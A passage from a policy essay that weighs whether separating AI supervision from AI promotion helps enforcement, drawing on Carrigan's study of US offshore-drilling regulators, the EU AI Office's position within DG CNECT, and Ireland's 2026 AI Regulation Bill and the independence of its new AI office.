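Christopher Carrigan, an American political scientist, doubts that the service's competing tasks explain the disaster. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), he points out that the officials who collected royalties worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling. He gives more weight to politics. Presidents and members of Congress had wanted more offshore oil, and a long period without a major spill had made light regulation look safe. Safety officials in a separate agency would have felt that pressure too.

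Carrigan accepts that an agency with several goals may be unclear about which comes first. But separation has a drawback when the tasks depend on each other, as leasing and safety do, because officials then have to coordinate across agencies. Prelude would present the same difficulty, since someone has to reconcile Digital Europe's requirement for commercial use with the supervisor's view of copyright law. Separate bodies might take longer to do this, but they would have to do it more openly.

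His argument is a serious objection to expecting much from an AI agency. If fear of falling behind America and China is what slows enforcement of the AI Act, a separate agency will face the same fear in Parliament, the Council and the national capitals. But the argument is a weaker defence of the overlap in DG CNECT. A department under general pressure to go easy on everyone can also have a particular reason to go easy on EUROPA, and separation would address that reason.

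The American cases don't show how large that benefit is. Both splits came with other changes in law, staff and public attention, and nobody knows how the old agencies would have performed if Congress and Salazar had not split them.

### Ireland's new AI office

Ireland had the same argument in 2026, on a smaller scale. Its government planned an AI office to coordinate the national authorities that enforce the AI Act. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* called the office an independent statutory body but put it under the department, whose job is to help business grow.

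The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had already asked for an independent office with its own budget and commissioner. In May 2026, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) told a parliamentary committee that the planned framework risked being "insufficiently independent", according to its *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity to promote effective regulation* (2026).

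On 9 June the Irish parliament's committee on AI published a report with 39 recommendations. The committee wanted the AI office to be a standalone state agency, outside the enterprise department, with its own budget and enough technical expertise, according to Foxxe Labs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, who belongs to a governing party, focused instead on the proposal for a citizens' assembly.

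The government published its Bill ten days later. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a guide for members of parliament, that the Bill made the office a separate legal body with a seven-member board and declared it independent in its functions. The Bill also let the enterprise minister appoint the board, remove members on certain grounds and direct the office to follow government policy on AI. The president signed the Bill into law on 21 July.

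The committee thus got a separate body, but one that must also promote AI. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) lists "Drive AI innovation and adoption" among the office's tasks. Spain's AI supervisor is also tasked with supporting innovation, as Lynch and Davis note. Combining promotion with supervision may do less harm in Ireland than in Brussels, because other regulators handle most of the enforcement in Ireland. But the enterprise minister is one of the Irish authorities that enforce the AI Act.

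The Bill's limits on the minister's directions would be worth copying in Brussels. According to Lynch and Davis, the minister must give directions in writing and lay a copy before parliament, and may not use them to influence decisions on fines. A similar rule for the AI Office would not require a new agency or much money. If Virkkunen wanted the head of the Office to take no action against EUROPA for six months, she would have to give that instruction in a document available to the European Parliament.
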